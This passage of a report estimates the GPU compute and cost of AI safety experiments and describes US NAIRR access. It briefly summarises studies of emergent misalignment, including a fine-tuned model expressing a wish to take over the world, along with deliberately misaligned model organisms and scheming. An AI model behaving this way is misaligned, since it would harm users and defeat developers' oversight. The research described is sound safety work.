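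In two further, much larger runs, 12 agents with eight H100s each spent a week training a single model against ten behaviours at once. One model had 32 billion parameters and the other had 72 billion. Each run had 96 H100s for the week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, not counting the machines that scored the results. An academic with four GPUs would need 24 weeks to get as many GPU-hours.

The last experiment needed the weights of an unfinished Claude model, so no outside group could have run it without Anthropic's help. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The main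 text gives no GPU count for this experiment.

### Would a percentage mean anything?

In a 2024 Science paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries and other costs as well as compute. A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute alone was about $1.7 billion.

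None of the leading labs appears to have published a figure in 2025 or 2026 showing how close it comes to a third. They don't disclose what share of their compute goes to safety research, how many GPU-hours their safety teams use in a year, how often they refuse those teams' requests for compute, or whether the teams get the newest chips. Individual papers sometimes state the hardware used for an experiment, as the August study did, but these figures can't be added up to a lab's total.

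Safety and capability research may overlap too much for safety's share of compute to be a meaningful figure. Training a model to hallucinate less makes it both safer and a better product. Superalignment aimed to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and such a system could probably do other AI research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so their safety study depended on an expensive model that Anthropic trained mainly to sell. Whether to count part of that training cost as safety spending is an accounting choice.

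Companies shouldn't be ranked by the percentages they report, because each would choose its own definition of safety. This also weakens the one-third proposal, since a lab could reach a third by relabelling work it already does. But a lab could report the GPU-hours each named team used, and the requests for compute it refused, without deciding what counts as safety. If OpenAI had given the senators the Superalignment team's GPU-hours and the amount of compute the company had secured by July 2023, they could have checked how much of the pledged compute had reached the team.

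## What does each kind of safety study cost in compute?

Safety experiments cost anywhere from a few dollars to millions of dollars in GPU time. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model to misbehave takes about an hour on one GPU. Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model several times, to learn how its training data affect its behaviour, takes more than a million GPU-hours.

Rental prices have risen during 2026. Silicon Data, a market tracker, put an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Renting without a long contract costs more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. The H200, whose larger memory suits big models, has become scarcer.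 Its rental price has risen 160% since January, compared with 35% for the H100, according to Ornn Data figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Older chips cost less per hour. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* gives an average of 6.77 yuan (about $1) an hour for an A100 in the Yangtze River Delta. The estimates below assume $3 per H100-hour and $1 per A100-hour. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so the two cost about the same per calculation. At Nebius's on-demand price, the H100 estimates would be 50% higher.

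### Theory and paid queries

Researchers who work on proofs or conceptual arguments need no GPUs. Those who test a closed model through its developer's paid API don't need their own either, because the model runs on the developer's GPUs and the researchers pay by the token.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10. If a completion and its scoring use 200 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, testing one model costs about $1.50. The whole study covered more than a million responses, which would cost about $2,000 at the same assumed rates. Tests of AI agents are much more expensive, because an agent may use a million tokens on one task. At that length, 200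 attempts would also cost about $2,000.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. Schreiber and Goldstein used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o, so they needed no GPUs for that part of their study. But the service did not give them checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, so they could not search for the moment when bad behaviour appeared, as they could with open-weight models. They could only lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and look at the final model.

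### Fine-tuning small models to misbehave

Researchers often train a model to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it, and call the result a model organism. This can take little compute. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish to take over the world. This finding, called emergent misalignment, prompted many follow-up studies, often on small open-weight models.

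In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how this misbehaviour spreads. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write bad responses about three topics (medicine, finance and sport) in four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). They then fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations and tested it on the others. The misbehaviour spread easily to new topics but less easily to new tasks. For instance, a model that learned to give bad medical tutoring was also a bad tutor in finance, but its critiques were less affected.

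The team fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra parameters. Each run used 4,100 examples, took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200, and cost $1 to $4. Fine-tuning all three models on all 12 combinations would take 12 to 45 GPU-hours, or $36 to $135. The training data may have cost more. The team kept 108,000 of Gemini's responses, good and bad, which would cost about $320 at 300 tokens each and $10 per million tokens.

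Askin and colleagues also tried to repair each misaligned model by fine-tuning it on good responses from each of the 12 combinations in turn. Almost any of the combinations restored good behaviour. For one base model, this takes 12 × 12 = 144 more runs, or up to 180 GPU-hours and $540. Such a project therefore costs hundreds of times as much as a single run, but a doctoral student with a few GPUs could still do it.

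Other projects have been somewhat larger. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports using about 1,000 GPU-hours in total, excluding preliminary experiments, with each run on a single A100 or 48 GB A40. At A100 prices, that is about $1,000. The paper also estimates that 100 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 80 GPU-hours.

Compute becomes a constraint when researchers repeat these experiments on bigger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five random seeds for each model organism with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The researchers had enough compute for only one seed for each 70-billion-parameter model organism.

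### Reading and steering a model's activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity as it processes text, and change that activity to see the effect. This requires enough memory to run the model, but usually no training. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the internals of an ordinary and a misaligned 32-billion-parameter model, using one to three A100s. One would have been enough if the researchers had loaded one model at a time.

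In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell when someone has tampered with its activity. They found a "steering vector" for each of nine concepts by comparing the model's activity on prompts about the concept with its activity on neutral prompts. Adding the vector for "cat" makes a model talk about cats. They added a vector while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the start of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

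The model nearly always answered no. The injection only raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers first gave the model a document explaining how such introspection could work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The main experiments took about 75 hours on H100-class GPUs, or roughly $225, and the whole project took about 600 hours, or roughly $1,800.

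Access to the weights greatly reduced the compute this study needed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could read the probability of "yes" directly from a single pass through the model. Researchers who could see only the model's answers would have to estimate that probability by asking repeatedly. They would need about 40,000 answers with the injection and as many without it to reliably detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, according to the usual rule for sample sizes.

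Working on realistic models also takes more of a researcher's time. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is a blog post by a researcher who tries to split a model's weights into parts with separate functions. The team's tests took less than an hour on toy models. After the switch to real models, the tests took more than three hours and the results were harder to interpret. Runs that use a few dollars more of GPU time can limit a researcher to one or two attempts a day instead of several.

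### Models with a trillion parameters

Memory becomes a much bigger problem with the largest open-weight models, some of which have about a trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision, the weights take

10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 TB.

The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which requires at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the weights to 0.5 TB, which fits on seven GPUs, within a single eight-GPU node. The compressed model may behave slightly differently from the original, which matters if the study is about rare behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB, which would fill 200 GPUs.

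LoRA avoids most of that. It leaves each large grid of weights W as it is and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

new weights = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million parameters. In rank-32 LoRA, B has 8,192 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold about 524,000 parameters, 0.8% as many as W. Only these parameters need gradients and the other values that training keeps in memory.

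If the added parameters number 10 billion, or 1% of a trillion-parameter model, they take 0.16 TB at 16 bytes each, on top of the memory for the frozen weights.

| Task | Memory | 80 GB GPUs, at least | Eight-GPU nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model at 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 4 |
| Running the model at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 16 TB | 200 | 25 |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 2.16 TB | 27 | 4 |
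| LoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.66 TB | 9 | 2 |

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. Each token still passes forwards and backwards through the whole model. Training just doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights, which reduces the arithmetic per token from about six operations per parameter to four.

Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its weights take 1.34 TB at 16 bits, enough to fill 17 GPUs, but the model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. If the 5,400 training examples had 500 tokens each, one run took 4 × 10^17 FLOP, equivalent to about 17 minutes of computing on a single H100. The job needs many GPUs only for their memory, so most of their computing power goes unused.

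Renting the 25 nodes for ordinary fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model costs $600 an hour, so a ten-hour job would cost $6,000. Finding 25 nodes with a fast network between them, and someone who can keep the job running, is harder than paying the rent.

### Sparse autoencoders for every layer

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate a model's activity into features with clearer meanings. It takes the list of numbers x that represents a token at one point in the model and computes a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original list from those features. Training minimises

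‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features),

where λ sets how strongly to penalise using many features.

One autoencoder is cheap to train. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, represents each token with 3,584 numbers. An autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of this model has about 0.94 billion parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 31 H100-hours. Running Gemma to produce the activity it trains on takes another 100 H100-hours, so the total is about 131 H100-hours, or $400.

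*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They cover three places in every layer of the two smaller models, but only a few layers of the largest. Counting versions with different values of λ, the team released over 2,000. Training them took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A fifth of that is about 44,000 H100-hours, or $130,000.

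A university with 300 H100s could supply this in six days if nobody else used them. Storage would be a bigger obstacle. Storing the activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes (TiB), and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, or 200 times as much. Training one autoencoder without delays also required reading more than a gibibyte a second from disk.

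Lieberum and colleagues found that storing the activity was at least ten times cheaper than producing it again, but an outside group might find the opposite. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 100 TiB for a month costs about $2,200, while running Gemma on the same text again costs about $300 in GPU time. A group that trains only a few autoencoders could therefore produce the activity as needed instead of storing it.

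DeepMind released the autoencoders because the cost of training them was limiting research outside industry. Anyone can now download one and use it on a workstation that can run the model. The successor release, Gemma Scope 2, covers all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Outside researchers can use these tools only on the models Google chose, so to study another large model this way, they would have to pay to train new autoencoders.

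### Pre-training models from scratch

Some safety questions concern what a model learns in pre-training, such as whether removing text about dangerous subjects makes the final model safer. Answering this properly means training at least two models that differ only in their data. Studies of poisoned data and of pre-training for alignment have used Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, for this kind of training.

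Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long pre-training takes on the GPUs that academics have. For each model and machine, they found the largest batch of examples that fit in memory, timed a few training steps, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training. They tried nearly 3,000 configurations, using about 2,000 GPU-hours. The table gives their shortest times, in days, for Pythia, a family of open models that many researchers use to study training. The last two columns convert the times on eight H100s to GPU-hours and to costs at 2026 prices.

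| Parameters | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s | H100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 192 | $600 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 576 | $1,700 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 768 | $2,300 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 | 2,880 | $8,600 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 | 6,144 | $18,400 |

Training Pythia-1B originally took three days on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues put it at 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days.

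Three of the methods behind this improvement have no real drawback. Researchers can compile the model, which translates its code into a form that runs faster on the GPU. They can use ready-made fast versions of common operations, such as FlashAttention. They can also set the GPU to ignore the least significant digits when it multiplies 32-bit numbers.

Three other methods save memory, normally at the expense of speed:

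- Activation checkpointing keeps only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when training needs them.
- Sharding splits the training state across the GPUs.
- Offloading moves some of the state to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower to reach.

Memory-saving methods can sometimes make training faster, because the freed memory leaves room for larger batches. For the Pythia models on several GPUs, the best combination of methods was 2.3 times as fast as the median one, which was slower than using no memory-saving methods. The best combination is hard to guess, but testing them takes only a few hours, which is worthwhile before a run that lasts weeks.

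The times are probably somewhat optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated from a few steps on random data and note that a full run may have extra overhead. For Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 8,600 GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's peak speed. That is 40% more than the benchmark's 6,144.

Buying GPUs is cheaper than renting them for a group that keeps them busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the hardware cost of one Pythia-1B run at about $600 on H100s, assuming the machine lasts five years. Renting costs about four times as much. A machine with eight RTX 3090 desktop cards, which they priced at about $21,000, could also do the run in 30 days.

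A real experiment needs several runs, and the bill grows in proportion:

total GPU-hours = versions of the data × random seeds × GPU-hours per run.

Comparing four versions of the data with three seeds each takes 12 training runs. For Pythia-6.9B, these would take about 74,000 H100-hours, cost about $220,000, and occupy a single eight-GPU node for 384 days. If there were a mistake in the data, the runs might have to be repeated.

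Askin and colleagues used less compute by working with an artificial language. They wanted to know whether a model that has seen more misaligned text in pre-training is easier to misalign later, so they pre-trained four copies of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) on made-up sequences of tokens. Every question had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 32.5% to 100% across the four training sets. They then trained all four models to give the aligned answer, before briefly fine-tuning them on misaligned answers to a single task in one domain.

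The share had little effect on how far the misalignment spread when the task was easy, but when it was hard, misaligned answers elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% as the share increased. Each pre-training run covered about 246 million tokens, which takes roughly eight minutes on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

It is unknown whether the same happens in ordinary language. Askin and colleagues call the experiment "computationally prohibitive" at the scale needed for meaningful statistics, but whether it is depends on the size of the model. By the benchmark, four runs of Pythia-1B would take 16 days on eight H100s and cost about $9,200, which some university groups could manage. But a model that small might be too weak to give informative answers. Four runs of a 70-billion-parameter model, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.6 million GPU-hours and cost $4.9 million.

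### Reinforcement learning on large models

Safety researchers use reinforcement learning to study problems such as reward hacking. Small experiments need little compute. For example, *In-Training Defenses* used one GPU per run for reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, the researchers also pushed the model's internal activity in an "evil" direction during training.

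Longer tasks and larger models quickly raise the cost. Training a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step and 8,000 tokens per attempt, uses 4.1 billion tokens. At 10 operations per parameter per token, the run takes 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 2,000 GPU-hours and $6,000. If the model works as an agent and uses 100,000 tokens per attempt, the run takes 25,000 GPU-hours and costs $75,000. The actual figures would be higher, because a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which uses GPUs less efficiently than ordinary training does.

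Memory requirements also grow, because the usual method keeps a reference copy of the model alongside the one in training, and often another copy to generate the attempts. For a trillion-parameter model, the two copies add 4 TB to the 16 TB of training state, bringing the minimum to 250 GPUs. LoRA can reduce the memory needed, but not the number of tokens.

### Do results on small models hold on larger ones?

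Researchers with few GPUs often have to assume that a small model behaves like a large one. Research on emergent misalignment shows that whether that assumption holds depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They compared each with a version trained on secure code, and repeated the comparison with a second seed. Only two models became consistently more misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. A group with access only to small models might have concluded that emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was a fluke.

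Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models, and the larger ones more strongly. That makes medical data a better choice for experiments with little compute. However, bad medical advice harms people, so it is less surprising that a model trained to give it also does badly on the test's questions about harm.

Other effects also change with model size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on their own outputs. Across six Qwen3 models, the change in harmful compliance rose steadily with size, from a slight decrease at 0.6 billion parameters to the largest increase at 32 billion. Tests on the smallest model alone would have missed the problem.

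Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated their experiment on two larger models. Both showed signs of detecting the injected concepts. The document about introspection helped the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, as it had helped the smaller one, but it reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. Llama comes from a different developer, so its size may not be the reason for the drop.

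Some findings have held up better. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily across topics than across tasks. This pattern appeared in models from three developers, though all the models were small. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers developed kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large.

A sensible approach is to explore an idea on small models and then confirm it on a few large ones, using more than one seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, insecure code had no significant effect on Llama-3.1-70B with one seed and a strong effect with the other. A team that had enough compute for only one run at that size would have reported whichever result it got.

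### Which machine does each study need?

The table lists the smallest kind of machine that could reasonably handle each study. A university cluster here means several hundred recent GPUs with a fast network, and a national machine means several thousand. Most figures come from the calculations above, so they are estimates of GPU cost that exclude salaries, storage and failed attempts.

| Kind of study | Compute | Price | Machine |
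|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, or queries to a closed model | No GPUs | Cost of the queries | One workstation |
| LoRA on a 7–14-billion-parameter model, one run | 0.3–1.3 GPU-hours | $1–4 | One workstation |
| Reading and steering a 32-billion-parameter model, whole project | 600 GPU-hours | $1,800 | One node |
| One sparse autoencoder for one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model | 130 GPU-hours | $400 | One node |
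| Pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model, four runs | 3,100 GPU-hours | $9,200 | One node |
| LoRA on a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits | 4 nodes at once | $96 an hour | University cluster |
| Reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model, one run with long tasks | 25,000 GPU-hours | $75,000 | University cluster |
| Pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 12 runs | 74,000 GPU-hours | $220,000 | University cluster |
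| Sparse autoencoders for every layer, as in Gemma Scope | 44,000 GPU-hours and 20 pebibytes of storage | $130,000 without storage | National machine |
| Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-parameter model | 25 nodes at once | $600 an hour | National machine |
| Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model, four runs | 1.6 million GPU-hours | $4.9 million | National machine |
| Pre-training a model the size of the largest Llama 3, one run | 31 million GPU-hours | $93 million | Frontier lab |

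## What can safety researchers in the United States get from NAIRR?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers at American universities and nonprofits free time on public supercomputers and credits for some companies' AI services. This is enough for most fine-tuning and interpretability studies and for pre-training small models. But pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model four times would take more than a tenth of the yearly capacity of NAIRR's best GPUs.

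NAIRR gives researchers access to computers it doesn't own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads NAIRR, matches applicants with computers that universities and national laboratories already run and with services that companies donate.

### From pilot to operations center

In 2020, Congress called for a task force to design a national resource for AI research. The task force suggested starting with a pilot, and an executive order from President Biden in October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch one (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). NSF opened the pilot in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners (insideHPC, *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot*, 2024).

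NAIRR's first round, in May 2024, supported 35 projects. After 18 months, NAIRR had reached more than 400 research teams and educators. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement (Bruch, 2026), reports that NAIRR had reached about 900, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. The San Diego figure is probably higher because it includes educators, who use NAIRR to teach courses. Neither total shows how much compute each project received, so a three-month test on a few GPUs may count the same as a year of heavy use.

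On 1 September 2026, San Diego announced that NSF had chosen it to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years, but NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending it on buying or operating the GPUs and other hardware that research projects use. The center will build a single web portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that provide machines, and gradually take over the pilot's work. NSF will review its performance after 24 months.

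The award comes to $7 million a year. Even if the center could spend it all on renting GPUs at $3 an hour, it would get only about 270 H100s. But support staff can help a group without engineers as much as extra GPUs can. In June 2025, for example, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center received NSF money to assign a staff collaborator to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine.

### How to apply

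Researchers new to a machine can request a start-up allocation to test their code and measure how much compute the full project will need. The allocation covers one resource for up to three months, and NAIRR caps the amount. Applicants fill in an online form, can attach a one-page document, and get an answer within two weeks.

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the procedure for a full allocation:

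1. The applicant submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time. It explains the goal, the compute needed, the support needed and the team's experience.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly cycle, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
3. A committee with representatives from every resource provider matches successful proposals to machines or credits. It can change the amount or the machine.
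4. NAIRR notifies the successful applicants within three months of submission. Getting them onto the machine takes another one to three weeks.

A team has 12 months to use its allocation. Every member must be affiliated with an eligible organisation in the United States, but people without US citizenship can use most of the machines. Nonprofits of any size qualify, so a small safety nonprofit can apply on the same terms as a large university. Start-ups and small businesses with federal grants can also apply, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

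The matching committee could be awkward for researchers who want to test a company's models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to NAIRR and their representatives may see the proposal. Applicants can have their proposals hidden from the companies, but only if they ask for government-funded machines and no company credits.

Guidance on Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page also asks teams to publish their findings and to make everything the project produces public "to the extent possible". Most academics would do this anyway, but a team that has trained a model to deceive people or found a reliable way around a model's safeguards would be less comfortable with it. The wording seems to allow teams to withhold anything dangerous.

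### Machines and credits

Dahan and colleagues list five machines with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs. Vista's GPUs are Grace Hopper chips, which combine an H100 with a conventional processor. The last column shows how many GPU-hours each machine could supply in four weeks if it ran only one project.

| Machine | Run by | H100-class GPUs | GPU-hours in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 | 409,000 |
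| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 | 306,000 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 91,000 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 54,000 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 54,000 |

NAIRR users can also apply for time on about 900 A100s, several hundred older GPUs, and less common AI chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. They share these machines with other researchers, because NSF also gives out time on many of them through ACCESS, its general programme for scientific computing.

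Horizon, the supercomputer planned for Austin, would add about three times the combined capacity of the five machines in the table, judging by its projected speed. The head of the Texas center expects NAIRR users to rely on the facility that will house it.

The companies' contributions are less dependable. By September 2025, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud had paused theirs, and they were still paused in January 2026. Microsoft Azure, IBM and Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, were still offering cloud computing. Voltage Park promises one million H100-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, worth about $3 million and enough to keep 114 GPUs busy for a year.

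OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models, which suits safety researchers who study closed models through paid queries. One sample request in NAIRR's training material is for about $16,000 of OpenAI credit over a year. At the rates assumed earlier, that would pay for about 1,600 attempts by an AI agent at long tasks.

### How large can an allocation be?

Dahan and colleagues give no maximum for a full allocation. Applicants must justify the amount they request, and the committee decides how much computing time is available.

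Sample requests in a webinar for applicants give some idea of how much compute researchers might request. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) rate one of them "excellent". The applicants had found that each training run took about 500 GPU-hours on A100s, and they planned 200 runs. They asked for 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi chips in San Diego. The Purdue request would occupy all 64 A100s listed for the university's Anvil machine for a month. It is equivalent to 17,000 H100-hours based on the chips' peak speeds, or 25,000 based on the twofold speed-up that the applicants had measured.

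Another sample asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. Michael and Middelkoop criticise the applicants for mentioning earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours without showing how these add up to the total, but they don't criticise the size of the request. Reviewers also want evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale before. A safety group that has only used four GPUs would therefore find it hard to get several hundred, and would do better to begin with a start-up allocation.

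The average allocation is probably in the same range as the "excellent" request. About 500 teams and educators joined NAIRR between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the 1,360 H100-class GPUs ran all year, they would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours, or about 24,000 for each of the 500. This estimate is rough because some of the 500 used other machines or only credits, and researchers from outside NAIRR used some of the H100 time.

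An allocation of 24,000 H100-hours, worth $72,000 at rental prices, would let an academic run four H100s nonstop for about 36 weeks. It would be enough to run the introspection study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues 40 times.

### What happened to safety as a priority

Safety was the main theme when NAIRR began. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, in early 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research:

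- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models more interpretable and private
- making them less vulnerable to attack
- assuring that they follow societal values and "safety guarantees"

Healthcare, the environment and education came second.

This lasted only a few months. The next call, which opened on 6 May 2024, listed eight general areas first, starting with AI methods for scientific discovery. "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" became one of five areas in a separate list of specific fields, alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. Biden was still president, so the 2025 change of government can't explain this first demotion.

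By September 2025, NAIRR had replaced both lists with a single list of six areas that no longer included the word "safety". The first area combines AI for scientific discovery with improving "AI interpretability, security and trust". The others cover automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and workforce training. The same six areas still applied in January 2026.

NAIRR's overall goals changed in a similar way. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from an NSF workshop, lists "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" among the pilot's aims. In NSF's 2025 call for bids, the equivalent goal is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The new center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, says its work is aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House's program to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

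The wording affects some safety researchers more than others. NAIRR still names interpretability as a priority, and work on attacks and defences fits under security. NAIRR also lists benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. But someone who wants to study whether models scheme against their developers has to present this as research on trust. Fit with the focus areas is one of six review criteria, and NAIRR considers projects outside those areas only "secondarily". It is unknown whether reviewers now turn down more safety proposals.

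NAIRR has always supported some projects outside its themes. The first 35 projects, chosen under the safety call, included work on the safety and security of language models, but the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) also describes projects on permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests. Of the three that went to Argonne National Laboratory, one was about trustworthy AI for science and the other two were about simulations and climate research. Useful safety work can also appear under other headings. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used DeltaAI to test whether compressed language models remain reliable and trustworthy, which matters to safety researchers who have to compress the largest models to run them.

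NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every project, but neither NSF's total nor San Diego's separates safety projects from the rest.

### Law and money

NAIRR still depends on decisions by the executive branch. President Trump revoked the order that created the pilot, but NSF kept the pilot running, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended the operations center. Both administrations have therefore supported NAIRR, but no law requires a future one to continue it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a statement from June 2025, pointed out that Congress had not fully authorised or fully funded NAIRR.

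The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced it in 2026 as S.4441, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.2385. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, NAIRR would include computing, datasets, places to test AI systems, and "structured access" to AI models. Structured access could help safety researchers in a way that GPUs can't, if it gave them more than the ordinary paid service does.

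MeriTalk reported that NAIRR still had no permanent status in September 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when the current one ends, so the CREATE AI Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before then.

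Funding for ACCESS is also temporary, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NSF award for ACCESS ends in 2027. A NAIRR allocation doesn't cover researchers' salaries, so a safety group could win thousands of GPU-hours and have nobody to use them. The grants that do pay salaries have become harder to get. The same article reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

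NSF has put more money into regional computing than into the operations center. In August 2026, it announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities work with state and local governments, companies and philanthropists to widen access to compute. That is slightly more than the cost of renting GPUs for one training run of the largest Llama 3 model. The money also has to cover training people, and the programme's stated purpose is scientific discovery across all disciplines.

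Some states have their own plans. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, but the work depends on later funding. New York is further along with Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes in the state that shares computers in Buffalo. Empire AI doesn't directly help researchers elsewhere, who still depend on NAIRR or their own institutions.

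### Is the level below the frontier enough?

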